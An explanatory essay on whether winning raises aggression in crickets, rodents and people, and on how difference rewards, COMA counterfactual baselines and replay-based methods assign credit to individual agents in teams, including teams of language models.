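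When several actions bring the same reward, something else determines which one a learner favours. Pigeons on a free-food schedule get the same amount of food whether they peck the wall or put their heads in the opening, and their evolved feeding behaviour appears to determine which they do. An agent that starts with no preferences comes to favour the actions that happened to precede its early wins. A pretrained language model falls between these two cases, because it starts with habits from its training data. The Qwen model trained on random rewards, for example, came to write code even more often than before.

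Animals and people may also treat doing something differently from doing nothing. In the threat game, a win strengthens whichever choice came before it, threat or restraint. But frequent free rewards made Jocham's participants press the button more, though they could equally well have learned to let the shapes go by. The rewards may have raised their motivation in general, without any misplaced credit. If plentiful rewards also increase threats, an animal or person on a winning streak could become more aggressive even though the policy-gradient calculation gives an average change of zero.

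## Does winning raise aggression even when aggression did not bring the win?

Winning without a fight makes male crickets more aggressive, at least for a few minutes. A male fights longer after a rival has fled from it, even if the two never fought. But in experiments on people so far, when researchers secretly decided who won a game, the winners were generally no more aggressive afterward than the losers.

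The winner effect is a rise in aggression, or in the chance of winning again, after a win. Biologists have found it in crickets, spiders, fish and rodents. One possible cause is that the animal credits the particular acts that came before the win. Another is that winning changes the animal's state, making every kind of aggression more likely for a while, whatever the animal did to win.

### Adding a state to the threat game

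In the threat game so far, only learning could change θ, the log-odds of threatening. Suppose the log-odds are now θ + m, where m is a state that fades by 5% per game and rises by 0.1 after every win:

after a win: m ← 0.95m + 0.1

after a loss: m ← 0.95m

An agent that wins 90% of its games gains 0.09 per game on average, so m levels off at about 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. If θ stays at 0, the agent then threatens in about 86% of its games. For an agent that wins 10% of its games, m levels off at 0.2, and the agent threatens in about 55%. The stronger player becomes more aggressive even though learning has given its threats no credit.

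If the learner credits a win to the action before it, a win after restraint makes the next threat less likely. This offsets the effect of wins after threats, so the average change in the threat game is zero. If winning instead changes the learner's state, a win makes the next threat more likely even after restraint, and the two effects add up.

The two mechanisms also differ after a break. Credit stays in θ until new games change it, but m fades. If the agent above pauses for the length of 60 games and m keeps fading at the same rate, the agent will threaten only about 52% of the time when it resumes.

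Credit should also favour the acts that the animal performed, and perhaps similar ones. A change of state should increase even aggressive acts that the animal didn't use when it won, and experiences other than winning might trigger that change.

Researchers have to rule out selection before testing either idea. Winners may fight harder in the next round simply because they were the most aggressive animals from the start.

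### The cricket tournaments

Rillich and Stevenson (2011), in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, ran knockout tournaments at two speeds to control for selection. They used adult male field crickets that had spent at least 24 hours alone, and matched each pair by weight. The winners of each round fought each other in the next, for three rounds.

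The researchers timed each fight and scored how far it escalated, from 0 for mutual avoidance to 6 for grappling. At level 2 the crickets fence with their antennae, at levels 3 and 4 one or both spread their jaws, and at level 5 the jaws interlock.

When fights were 5 minutes apart, the three rounds had 204, 102 and 51 fights. The median fight lasted 6 seconds in the first round, 8 in the second and 11 in the third. The median level rose from 5 to 6, and nearly all third-round fights ended in grappling.

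With 20 minutes between fights, the fights no longer got longer from round to round. Median durations were 7, 6 and 5 seconds across rounds of 72, 36 and 18 fights. Third-round fights were shorter (p = 0.04) and less intense (p = 0.003) than those in the faster tournament. Both tournaments selected winners in the same way, so selection can't explain why fights got longer in only one of them.

Crickets that had already won a fight also beat inexperienced ones in 73% of 49 encounters (p = 0.019) and usually started the contest.

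An ordinary learned change wouldn't vanish in 20 minutes without any new fights. In their review *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, Stevenson and Rillich (2012) conclude that such a brief effect need not involve learning and memory. But a learner that forgot quickly enough could produce the same pattern, so the timing is only suggestive.

### Winning without fighting, and fighting without winning

Even if crickets do credit their aggression for a win, the tournaments don't show that the credit is mistaken, because fighting hard probably does help a cricket win. Rillich and Stevenson therefore tested the effects of fighting and winning separately.

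In one experiment, 62 inexperienced crickets each met a previously defeated rival twice, 5 minutes apart. The rivals retreated at once. The researchers then paired these easy winners with each other. Their 31 fights lasted a median of 10 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds in 30 fights between inexperienced crickets (p = 0.0041), and escalated further (p = 0.047). The median escalation level was 5 in both groups, but fewer of the easy winners' fights ended at a low level.

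In the other experiment, 64 inexperienced crickets fought twice, and each time the researchers separated the pair after 4 seconds, before either had won. When these crickets later fought without interruption, their 32 fights lasted a median of 11 seconds (p = 0.0065 against the same inexperienced group). Their level of aggression was not significantly higher.

So either winning or fighting alone can make a cricket more aggressive. Crediting fighting for a win can't easily explain either result, because the crickets didn't fight in the first experiment and didn't win in the second.

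Experiences without an opponent have a similar effect. Stevenson and Rillich describe experiments in which crickets that had flown on a tether for a few minutes fought two to three times longer than usual. After flying, losers that would normally have avoided other males for hours were ready to fight again within 15 minutes. Losers also became aggressive after occupying a shelter. This effect first appeared after 2 minutes in the shelter, peaked after 15, and declined within 15 minutes of the shelter's removal. Flying and sitting in a shelter are very different actions, so it is hard to see how crediting either would strengthen biting.

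### What the drugs blocked

The chemical messenger octopamine, which acts in insects much as noradrenaline does in mammals, seems to link these experiences. Rillich and Stevenson injected crickets near the brain with drugs that block the receptors for different messengers, then ran tournaments with 5 minutes between fights.

The table gives the median fight durations for all tournaments. Each p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the three rounds did not really differ.

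| Crickets | Gap between fights | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | p, duration | p, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 min | 6 s | 8 s | 11 s | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Untreated | 20 min | 7 s | 6 s | 5 s | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Injection without a drug | 5 min | 7.5 s | 10 s | 13.5 s | 0.0036 | 0.013 |
| Propranolol (vertebrate adrenaline receptors) | 5 min | 7 s | 11 s | 11 s | 0.0056 | 0.0093 |
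| Yohimbine (tyramine receptors) | 5 min | 3 s | 10.5 s | 13 s | 0.0076 | 0.0078 |
| Fluphenazine (dopamine receptors) | 5 min | 3 s | 14 s | 14 s | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Epinastine (octopamine receptors) | 5 min | 4 s | 5 s | 5 s | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Only epinastine abolished the winner effect. The 23 third-round fights in that group were shorter (p = 0.04) and less intense (p < 0.001) than the 16 in the group given a drug-free injection. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first round, but the p-value for duration was 0.08, so epinastine may also have made inexperienced crickets slightly less willing to fight. Epinastine also blocked the effects of flying and of holding a shelter.

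The drug results alone don't show whether winning changes an insect's state or strengthens the behavior that came before the win, because octopamine also carries reward signals in insects. In honeybees, stimulating a single octopamine neuron can replace sugar in a learning task. Rillich and Stevenson suggest that seeing an opponent retreat is rewarding, and they later extended this idea to flying and holding a shelter. But a reward can make an animal readier to fight without strengthening whatever it did just before. The brief effects of such different experiences suggest that this is what happens.

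### Room for credit

Some of the easy winners may still have credited aggression for the win. Crickets first touch antennae, and a defeated rival may run when the other cricket lunges or opens its jaws. Rillich and Stevenson describe these retreats as happening without any aggressive interaction, but on their scale an attack followed by an immediate retreat is typical of a meeting with a previous loser. If some of the easy winners threatened first, the retreat could have rewarded the threat, and the credit could have spread to fighting.

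The interrupted fights are also an imperfect control, because some crickets may respond to the sudden removal of their opponent by hand as if it had fled. About 31% of the crickets in these fights jerked their bodies, a display that every normal winner made.

One could test for credit by controlling which display makes a rival retreat. In one group of crickets, the rival would retreat only after the cricket spread its jaws. In another, it would retreat only after the cricket fenced with its antennae. If crickets credit the display that worked, each group should later use that display more. If winning changes their state instead, both groups should use both displays more.

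Mammals may have both mechanisms. In *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler attribute the winner effect in the California mouse, a territorial species, partly to the testosterone that follows a victory and partly to the experience of winning. The effect can last 2 to 6 days in rodents but only a few minutes in crickets, so the rodent effect looks more like learning. But experience could have this effect without the animal crediting a particular act, since a winner might also become a better fighter or less fearful.

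### Rigged competitions between people

In human experiments, researchers can choose the winner at random, so that winners don't differ systematically from losers before the contest. Many of these experiments measured testosterone because of a theory that winning raises it and that the rise then makes the winner more dominant or aggressive. Those that didn't also measure aggression can't show whether winning raises it.

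*Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour* (Carré, Campbell and colleagues, 2013) measured testosterone and aggression in 237 students. The students played a boxing or volleyball video game, which the researchers had secretly set to be very easy or very hard. They then played a different game for money against what they thought was another person. One button earned points, another protected them, and a third took points from the opponent, who kept provoking the students by stealing theirs. The students couldn't keep the points they took, so taking them only hurt the opponent.

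Winning raised men's testosterone by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to losing, but made no difference to women's. Winning had no overall effect on aggression (p = 0.804). Male winners were somewhat more aggressive than male losers, and female winners were somewhat less aggressive than female losers, but this difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.119).

The effect in the study's title is indirect. Winning tended to raise testosterone, and men whose testosterone rose more also attacked more, so a statistical analysis linked winning to aggression through testosterone. Changes in testosterone accounted for about 7% of the variation in men's aggression, and the relation was almost the same for winners and losers.

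However, the researchers randomly assigned the wins, not the changes in testosterone, so something else about the men could have affected both their hormones and their aggression. Carré and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make strong causal claims. If the indirect path is real, some other effect of winning or losing must have largely cancelled it out. Losers found the game much more frustrating, which could have been that effect, but their ratings of frustration did not predict aggression.

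If people credited the acts that came before a win, those who had won at boxing should have become more aggressive than those who had won at volleyball. The type of game made no detectable difference, but punching the air in front of a games console may be too unlike stealing points for much credit to carry over.

### When the winners calmed down

The experiment in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* (Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues, 2017) was closer to the threat game. In it, 326 people competed in a ten-round speed test, alone or in pairs, against opponents who were really video recordings. Before each round, players chose how loud a blast of noise the opponent would hear if the opponent lost. The computer had already fixed the results so that winners won eight rounds and losers lost eight, so the noise setting had no effect on who won.

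Among people competing alone, winners chose quieter blasts as the rounds went on and losers chose louder ones. Losing teams also became more aggressive, while winning teams showed no clear change. Neither mechanism predicts that winners would choose quieter blasts. Players who credited whatever came before a win would tend to keep the same setting, and players whom winning made more aggressive in general would choose louder blasts.

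Provocation probably explains much of the difference, because losers heard eight blasts, most of them loud, and winners heard only two. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of winning, but it shows that eight wins in ten rounds don't necessarily make people more aggressive.

Men's testosterone did not differ significantly between winners and losers in either kind of contest, and Oxford and colleagues found no systematic link between changes in testosterone and aggression. They cite a review in which 47% of studies found higher testosterone in winners than in losers, 49% found no such effect and 4% found the reverse.

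Wu, Eisenegger and colleagues (2017) had 166 men compete in a rigged Tetris contest and, in another null result, found that winning had no overall effect on testosterone. Among men who began with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol, testosterone fell by about 9% after a narrow win. The paper, *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition*, reports no measure of aggression, so it does not directly test the second half of the theory.

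Giving people testosterone is a more direct test of that half. According to *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, men in early studies who took very high doses for weeks responded more aggressively to provocation in the point-stealing game. A later study with a single dose found an increase only in men who were highly dominant or had little self-control. A brief rise in testosterone after a game is much smaller than the rise from weeks of high doses, so the early studies are weak evidence about ordinary wins.

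A better experiment would have winners and losers exert the same effort and face the same provocation. Longman, Surbey and colleagues (2018) used a suitable contest in *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort*. They paired student rowers of similar ability, had both row for ten minutes, and showed on a screen that one of them, chosen at random, had won. They studied testosterone and mating rather than aggression, but a researcher could add the point-stealing game afterwards.

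### When fighting is its own reward

Winning may also raise aggression because fighting feels good. In that case, an animal could attack more without misjudging what caused its wins.

In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?* (Börchers, Carl and colleagues, 2023), rats spent ten minutes a day in each of two compartments. One was empty, and in the other they met a rat about 30% lighter, which they could usually dominate. After four days, both males and females spent more time in the compartment where they had met the lighter rat. A drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors abolished this preference when given just before the test. Rats that had just won also had higher dopamine turnover in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward and motivation.

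The other compartment was empty, so the rats' preference may have come partly from having company rather than from winning. But the rats spent much more time on aggressive than on friendly behaviour, and mice will press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker mouse. Dai and Lin's review *Dopamine modulation of aggression* (2025) reports that blocking D1 receptors stopped mice from working for such chances and also prevented the rise in aggression after winning.

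In the threat game, this amounts to an extra reward for the threat itself. Suppose a threat adds 0.05 to the agent's reward whether the agent wins or loses. The action values are then 0.95 for threatening and 0.90 for holding back, and at p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, θ rises by an average of 0.0025 per game. It rose by the same amount earlier, when threats raised the win rate from 90% to 95%. The agent correctly learns to threaten more, although its threats don't help it win.

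### Dopamine in new and practised fighters

Dai and Lin describe dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens as a signal of how well a social encounter is going. Dopamine rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when the mouse is under attack and loses. This looks like a reward signal that could assign credit, but they found little direct evidence that dopamine there promotes attacks.

Dopamine does matter for becoming aggressive. Its main source in these experiments was the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. When researchers removed an enzyme that the cells there need to make dopamine, inexperienced male mice failed to develop consistent attacks over eight days of meeting intruders, while normal mice became steadily more aggressive. But practised fighters attacked as much as before after losing the enzyme.

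Similarly, haloperidol, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors, reduced attacks by mice that were new to fighting but had no significant effect on mice that had won 20 daily fights.

A policy-gradient learner would behave in much the same way. It would never learn to attack without a reward signal, but once it had learned, switching off the signal would leave its policy unchanged. So these results are compatible with credit assignment.

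Dai and Lin favour a different explanation, based on the lateral septum, another region that receives dopamine. In an inexperienced mouse, cells there inhibit one another and block signals that would lead to aggression. Dopamine weakens this inhibition and lets the signals through. After repeated fights, the inhibition is weaker even without dopamine. On this account, experience causes a lasting change that makes aggression in general more likely, so a long-lived winner effect doesn't have to come from crediting particular acts.

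### Stimulation at any moment

The timing of dopamine can distinguish credit from a change of state, because only credit has to depend on which act the reward follows.

Willmore, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural and dopaminergic signatures of resilience*, exposed mice to a new aggressor every day for ten days. Some mice later avoided other mice, while others remained sociable. Among males, the sociable mice had fought back more often when attacked. The researchers then used light to stimulate dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, in some mice at random times during the attacks and in others when a computer detected that the mouse was fighting back.

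Both kinds of stimulation made the mice more resilient and made them behave more like the resilient animals. Dai and Lin report that the stimulated mice became more likely to fight back when attacked, whether or not the stimulation coincided with fighting. They take this as evidence against the idea that dopamine in that brain region reinforces actions moment by moment.

Random stimulation follows fleeing, freezing and fighting back alike. If its only effect were to assign credit to the mouse's latest act, the effects should cancel on average, as they do in the threat game. A change in the mouse's state would better explain an increase in fighting back, perhaps by making an attack less unpleasant or the mouse less afraid.

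Dopamine can still reinforce single actions. In the earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, it strengthened one chosen movement, and random stimulation removed the preference. Its effects may differ between brain regions, and Dai and Lin contrast the nucleus accumbens with the dorsal striatum, where there is evidence that dopamine reinforces individual actions. The mice in Willmore's experiment were defending themselves against stronger opponents, so the result may not apply to an animal that attacks after a win.

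### What a brain-like learner would have to copy

A learner doesn't need to copy anything from the brain to credit its recent actions, because ordinary TD and policy-gradient learners already do so.

To show the crickets' winner effect, the original threat-game agent would need something like m, a quantity that carries over from one contest to the next, rises after a win and makes every aggressive act more likely. It has no such quantity, because it keeps only its learned parameters between games.

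A designer could add m to imitate an animal. A neural network with a memory that survives between games could develop something similar, because it could base its next move on its recent results. The threat game would not reward this, so it would have to arise by chance or carry over from another task. But ordinary learning could produce it in a game where a winning streak was a good time to attack.

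A designer could give an agent something like the pleasure of fighting by changing only its reward, for example by giving it points for damaging opponents as well as for winning. Better credit assignment wouldn't remove the resulting aggression, because the aggression would actually have earned points.

To copy the gate in the lateral septum, a reinforcement learner would need a parameter that all its aggressive actions share and that early experience changes permanently. Neural networks already have shared parameters of this kind, as in the agent that learned to threaten stubborn opponents because threats worked on timid ones.

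In a program, unlike in an animal, researchers can test directly whether winning raises aggression through a passing state or through learned credit. Clearing the agent's memory between games would remove the passing state without erasing what the agent had learned. If its parameters were frozen instead, it would assign no further credit, but the state could still rise and fall with its wins.

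## How do difference rewards and counterfactual baselines work in a team?

Both methods estimate how much the team's score depended on one agent's action. A difference reward subtracts the score the team would have got if that agent had taken a default action, such as standing idle. A counterfactual baseline subtracts the average result of all the actions the agent might have taken. An agent that attacked gets no credit for the attack if its teammates would have won anyway.

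### One reward for everyone

Suppose a team of three scores 10 if at least two members guard their base, and 0 otherwise. All three act at once, and each can guard, attack or stand idle. If agents 1 and 2 guard and agent 3 attacks, the team scores 10, so under a shared reward each agent gets 10. A policy-gradient learner without a baseline then makes agent 3 more likely to attack, just as it makes agents 1 and 2 more likely to guard.

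If agents 1 and 2 always guard, the team scores 10 whether agent 3 attacks or guards, so agent 3's updates cancel on average, as in the threat game. Agent 3 can still drift by chance towards attacking every time.

Teammates who vary their actions add more noise. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each guard in 90% of games, while agent 3 guards in half and attacks in the other half. Agent 3's choice decides the score only when exactly one teammate guards, which happens in 18% of games. The team scores 9.9 on average when agent 3 guards and 8.1 when it attacks. But in 81% of games both teammates guard, and the shared reward reinforces whichever action agent 3 took.

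Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare a shared team reward to paying employees in stock options. Employees gain when the company does well, but in a large company each employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

### The score without one agent

Their remedy is to pay each agent only for the difference it makes:

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

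Here z is the list of everyone's actions and G is the team score. Wolpert and Tumer named one such reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. If the default action is "do nothing", the second term is roughly the score in a world where the agent "had never existed", as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) puts it.

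In the example, replacing agent 1's action with idling leaves one guard and a score of 0, so agent 1 gets 10 − 0 = 10. Agent 2 gets 10 for the same reason. Replacing agent 3's attack with idling leaves both guards and a score of 10, so agent 3 gets 10 − 10 = 0. The table shows three other cases.

| Actions of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Team score | Shared rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
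| Guard, guard, attack | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Guard, guard, attack that costs the team 2 points | 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, −2 |
| Guard, attack, attack | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Guard, guard, guard | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team score. In the first row they add up to 20, because the team needed both guards.

An agent can't raise its difference reward, D_i, at the team's expense. Its action affects only the first term of D_i, because the default action replaces it in the second. If its teammates' actions stay the same, any switch by the agent therefore changes D_i and G by the same amount. For example, when agent 1 guards and agent 2 idles, agent 3 can raise both G and its difference reward from 0 to 10 by guarding.

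The shared reward also passes this test, since it is the same formula with nothing subtracted. The difference reward's advantage is that it contains less noise from the teammates. When the teammates guard 90% of the time, agent 3 gets 0 for every attack. For guarding, it gets 10 in the 18% of games where its guarding changed the result and 0 in the rest. That averages 1.8, which is the gap between 9.9 and 8.1.

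The argument needs more care when teammates can react. If agent 3 charges first and agent 1 guards in response, the guarding is partly an effect of the charge. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by replacing everything the agent's action affected, including its teammates' later moves, with fixed values. This keeps the reward aligned with the team score and avoids having to work out how the teammates would otherwise have behaved.

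### Choosing the default

Any fixed default keeps the reward aligned, but some defaults remove much more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer tested this with 60 agents that each chose which nights of the week to go to a bar. A night with x visitors added x·e^(−x/c) to the team score, where c is a constant, so empty and overcrowded nights both added little.

The experiments used three default actions: staying at home, going every night, and an imaginary "average" action that spread the visits evenly over the week. The average action did well in every version of the problem. Staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights per agent increased. Going every night did badly when agents went on only a few nights, but caught up when they went on six. The shared reward gave poor results in every version.

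A bad default can also cause committal behaviour, as low baselines do in the single-agent case. Suppose the default is to idle, which lets an intruder in and loses the team 5 points. With two teammates guarding, agent 3 now gets +5 for attacking and +5 for guarding. The ranking is still correct, since the two actions are equally good, but a policy-gradient learner without a baseline will reinforce whichever one it tried.

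The average action worked well in the bar because it approximates what Wolpert and Tumer call the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the team's expected score when the agent picks an action at random from its own policy. They found this utility awkward to use directly because the agent's policy changes as it learns, which changes the reward.

*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) proved that difference rewards help two agents find the best pair of actions when each of those actions scores below average against the partner's current behaviour. In the paper's model, though, the difference reward amounts to adding a positive constant to every action's payoff, which weakens selection in general. The best action declines more slowly while it scores below average, but by the same algebra it would also spread more slowly once it scored above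 average.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found a way to use the agent's own policy as the default. Their method, COMA, trains one critic for the whole team and gives agent i the advantage

A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′ | τ_i) Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by u′)

Here u is the list of everyone's actions, and τ_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. The sum over every action u′ that agent i could take is the counterfactual baseline. It weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it, while keeping the other agents' current actions the same.

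When agents 1 and 2 guard, every action by agent 3 leads to a score of 10, so its advantage is 10 − 10 = 0. Suppose agent 1 guards half the time and every other choice would lose. Its advantage for guarding is then

10 − (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = +5

If agent 1 already guards 90% of the time, the baseline is 9 and the advantage is only +1, but the agent's difference reward is still 10.

Foerster and colleagues prove that the counterfactual baseline, like an ordinary one, leaves the average update unchanged. This holds for any policy, so the baseline also avoids the problem that the aristocrat utility has when the policy changes.

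So with exact values, COMA only reduces the noise. The table shows the updates, before multiplying by the step size, to agent 3's log-odds of guarding when agent 3 guards half the time and its teammates guard 90% of the time.

| What agent 3 learns from | Average update | Average squared update |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.45 | 22.5 |
| Shared reward minus its average of 9 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Difference reward, idle default | 0.45 | 2.25 |
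| COMA's advantage | 0.45 | 1.125 |

In this small team, an ordinary baseline already removes most of the noise, and COMA halves what is left. If both teammates always guard, the difference reward and COMA's advantage are zero in every game. Agent 3 then stops drifting but doesn't unlearn anything, so if it already attacks 70% of the time, it will go on doing so.

### COMA in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. A separate learner controlled each unit on one team, and the game's own program controlled an identical enemy team. Each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. The researchers couldn't rewind StarCraft to an exact earlier moment and replay it, so they had to estimate what other actions would have led to.

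COMA's critic takes the game state and the teammates' actions as input, and outputs a value for each action of one agent. With five agents and ten actions each, it has ten outputs, while a network with one output for every joint combination of actions would have 100,000.

The researchers ran each method 35 times. The table gives the average percentage of games won at the end of training. The column for independent learners shows the better of two versions on each map.

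| Battle | COMA | Team critic, ordinary baseline | Independent learners | Hand-coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average of the learning methods on every map. The method in the second column is the best comparison for testing the counterfactual baseline, because it also learned action values with a team critic. COMA's average was 4 to 10 points higher, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the battle with wraiths. In the mixed battle, a simple rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time did better than every learning method.

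These results don't show whether COMA reduced needless attacks, since the researchers measured only wins. The team also received rewards for damaging enemy units and 10 points for each kill, so an attack could earn credit without helping the team win.

### When the critic is wrong

The argument that COMA adds no bias assumes that the critic's values are correct. Suppose agents 1 and 2 guard, and agent 3 attacks 90% of the time, although its attack makes no difference. Attacking and guarding should then have the same value for agent 3. The critic was trained on many attacks and correctly values attacking at 10, but it had few examples of agent 3 guarding and values guarding at 8. The baseline is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so attacking gets +0.2 and guarding gets −1.8. The average update therefore pushes agent 3 towards attacking. As agent 3 guards less often, the critic also gets less data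 to correct the error.

In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) found signs of this problem in two small games. In one, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other, predators had to stay close to a prey that moved at random. COMA did well with three rovers, but with five or eight predators it did worse than agents that learned on their own from the shared reward. Its critic made especially large errors in the rover game, where it tended to overestimate.

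Their alternative, Dr.Reinforce, applies the aristocrat utility to the reward at each step instead of to a critic's estimate of all future reward. This method, which needs to know the reward function, learned good policies at every team size they tried. A second version, which learns the reward function from experience, beat COMA throughout but fell well short of the first with larger teams of rovers. Predicting the next reward is easier than predicting a long-run value, partly because the reward function doesn't change as the agents learn.

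However, this simplification means that an early action gets credit, on average, only for its immediate effect. Dr.Reinforce subtracts the average over the agent's own actions at every step, so its later rewards average zero whatever situation the agent has brought about. If an agent opens a gate and the team wins through it ten steps later, opening the gate gets no credit. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that Dr.Reinforce has the same average update as the shared reward, but the proof assumes that an agent's earlier actions don't affect later situations. The problem matters less in the rover game, where each step towards a landmark is rewarded almost at once. COMA's values include later rewards, so an accurate critic would give credit for opening the gate.

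### Replaying a fire

A simulator that can return to an exact earlier moment lets researchers check a critic's credit directly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes one in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads partly at random. At each step, the program replays the fire with the same random events but without one agent's treatment. The agent's reward is the burning that its treatment prevented in that step.

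Over eight pairs of training runs, the average burn score was 20.9% with these difference rewards and 26.6% with a shared reward. The difference rewards did better in all eight pairs. They also did better in all eight when compared with a reward that counted how many cells each agent treated in or next to the fire. That reward was also individual, but it credited agents for treating those cells whether or not the treatment was needed.

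Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward. The trained critics did well by the usual standard, explaining about 90% of the variation in the team's returns. But Moghaddasi replayed each possible action to the end of the fire and found that the critics' credit was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

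A critic can predict returns well and still be useless for assigning credit, because a single action usually affects the return much less than everything else does. Say returns vary by about 10 points from game to game and the critic is typically off by 3, so it explains 91% of the variance. If attacking instead of guarding changes the return by only 0.3, the critic's typical error is ten times that effect.

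With eight agents, replay needs eight extra simulations of every step. Moghaddasi's training reward also measures effects only one step ahead, so a crew that digs a firebreak far from the flames earns nothing for it at the time. Replaying to the end of the fire gives such noisy results that 256 replays per action weren't enough to rank an agent's actions reliably.

### Teams of language models

Researchers now use the same comparisons to train teams of language models, which often work in turn and get one reward for the final answer. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The Thinker gets the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets zero, whereas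 a shared reward would have reinforced whatever it wrote.

In the main comparison, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 1 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for all four models tested. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a set of competition problems called AMC23, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. Some of the gains may have come from the extra computation the method used.

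Removing a whole agent measures the value of having it on the team, but not the value of a single message it wrote. To measure a message's value, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace it with another that the same agent might have written, then let the rest of the team finish. They repeat this several times and compare the average rewards. If the written record contains everything that later agents read, the team can restart from any point in it, and the only remaining error is sampling noise.

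With four repeats per message, the method's ranking of alternative messages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a more careful estimate that used 16 repeats. Two of those 16-repeat estimates correlated at 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. After training, a two-agent team solved 82.8% of MATH-500 with this method, 74.5% when all messages in a run shared one score, and 69.3% with a team critic.

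The method worked less well in longer chains of agents. When the researchers split the repeats in half and ranked the first agent's messages with each half, the two rankings agreed at 0.64 in a chain of two but only 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise grew somewhat, but agreement fell mainly because the first message made so little difference to the final answer that there was almost nothing to rank. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, adds that the method needs more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

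*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra reward checks by fitting a formula that scores each agent's action separately and adds up the scores. It then samples how later agents would have responded to a different action, and uses the formula to score the result. This extends the aristocrat utility to agents that act in turn, so an agent gets credit for changing what its teammates do. On Python programming tasks, the shortfall from the best possible reward during training was 61% smaller than with a shared reward.

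Adding up points for each action can misplace credit when actions matter only in combination. If the three agents in the guard example each guard half the time during training, the best additive formula gives 5 points for guarding, which is correct on average. But if agent 3 moves last and attacks after seeing both teammates guard, the formula gives its attack −2.5 even though the attack makes no difference. Deshmukh and colleagues can also add points for pairs of actions, which solved a different game. In the guard example, the best-fitting points for pairs are zero because the result depends on all three agents together.

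### Wins with spare contributors

If all three agents guard, the team scores 10, and it would still score 10 with any one of them missing. Each agent's difference reward is therefore 10 − 10 = 0, even though the guards together produced the whole score. Similarly, two crews in Moghaddasi's simulator each receive zero when they treat the same cells in the same way.

These zero rewards harm learning less than they appear to. They are correct, because any one agent could stop guarding without hurting the team. If one does stop, the other two become essential and get 10 each. Suppose each agent independently guards with probability p. An agent's guarding changes the result only when exactly one of the other two guards, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The average difference reward for guarding is therefore 5 points when p is 50%, 1.8 when p is 90% and about 0.2 when p is 99%. The incentive to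 guard weakens as guarding becomes more common, but it never becomes an incentive to stop.

The opposite problem can hold learning back more. When only one agent guards, it also gets zero, because the team loses with or without it. Moghaddasi describes a variant called D++ that adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the score changes. Adding one copy of a lone guard would bring the score to 10, so the agent can learn that guarding is useful if another agent joins in.

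Zero for everyone is an unsatisfying description of who won the game. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines degrees of responsibility for such cases. An agent's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before its action becomes decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calculates that each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 election, since five others would have to switch, and 1 in a 6–5 election. With three guards, one other agent has to stop before any guard becomes essential, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

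Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the score itself among the agents. Each agent gets the average of what it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over every possible order. With three guards, only the second to arrive changes the score, so each gets 10/3. With two guards and an attacker, the guards get 5 each and the attacker gets 0.

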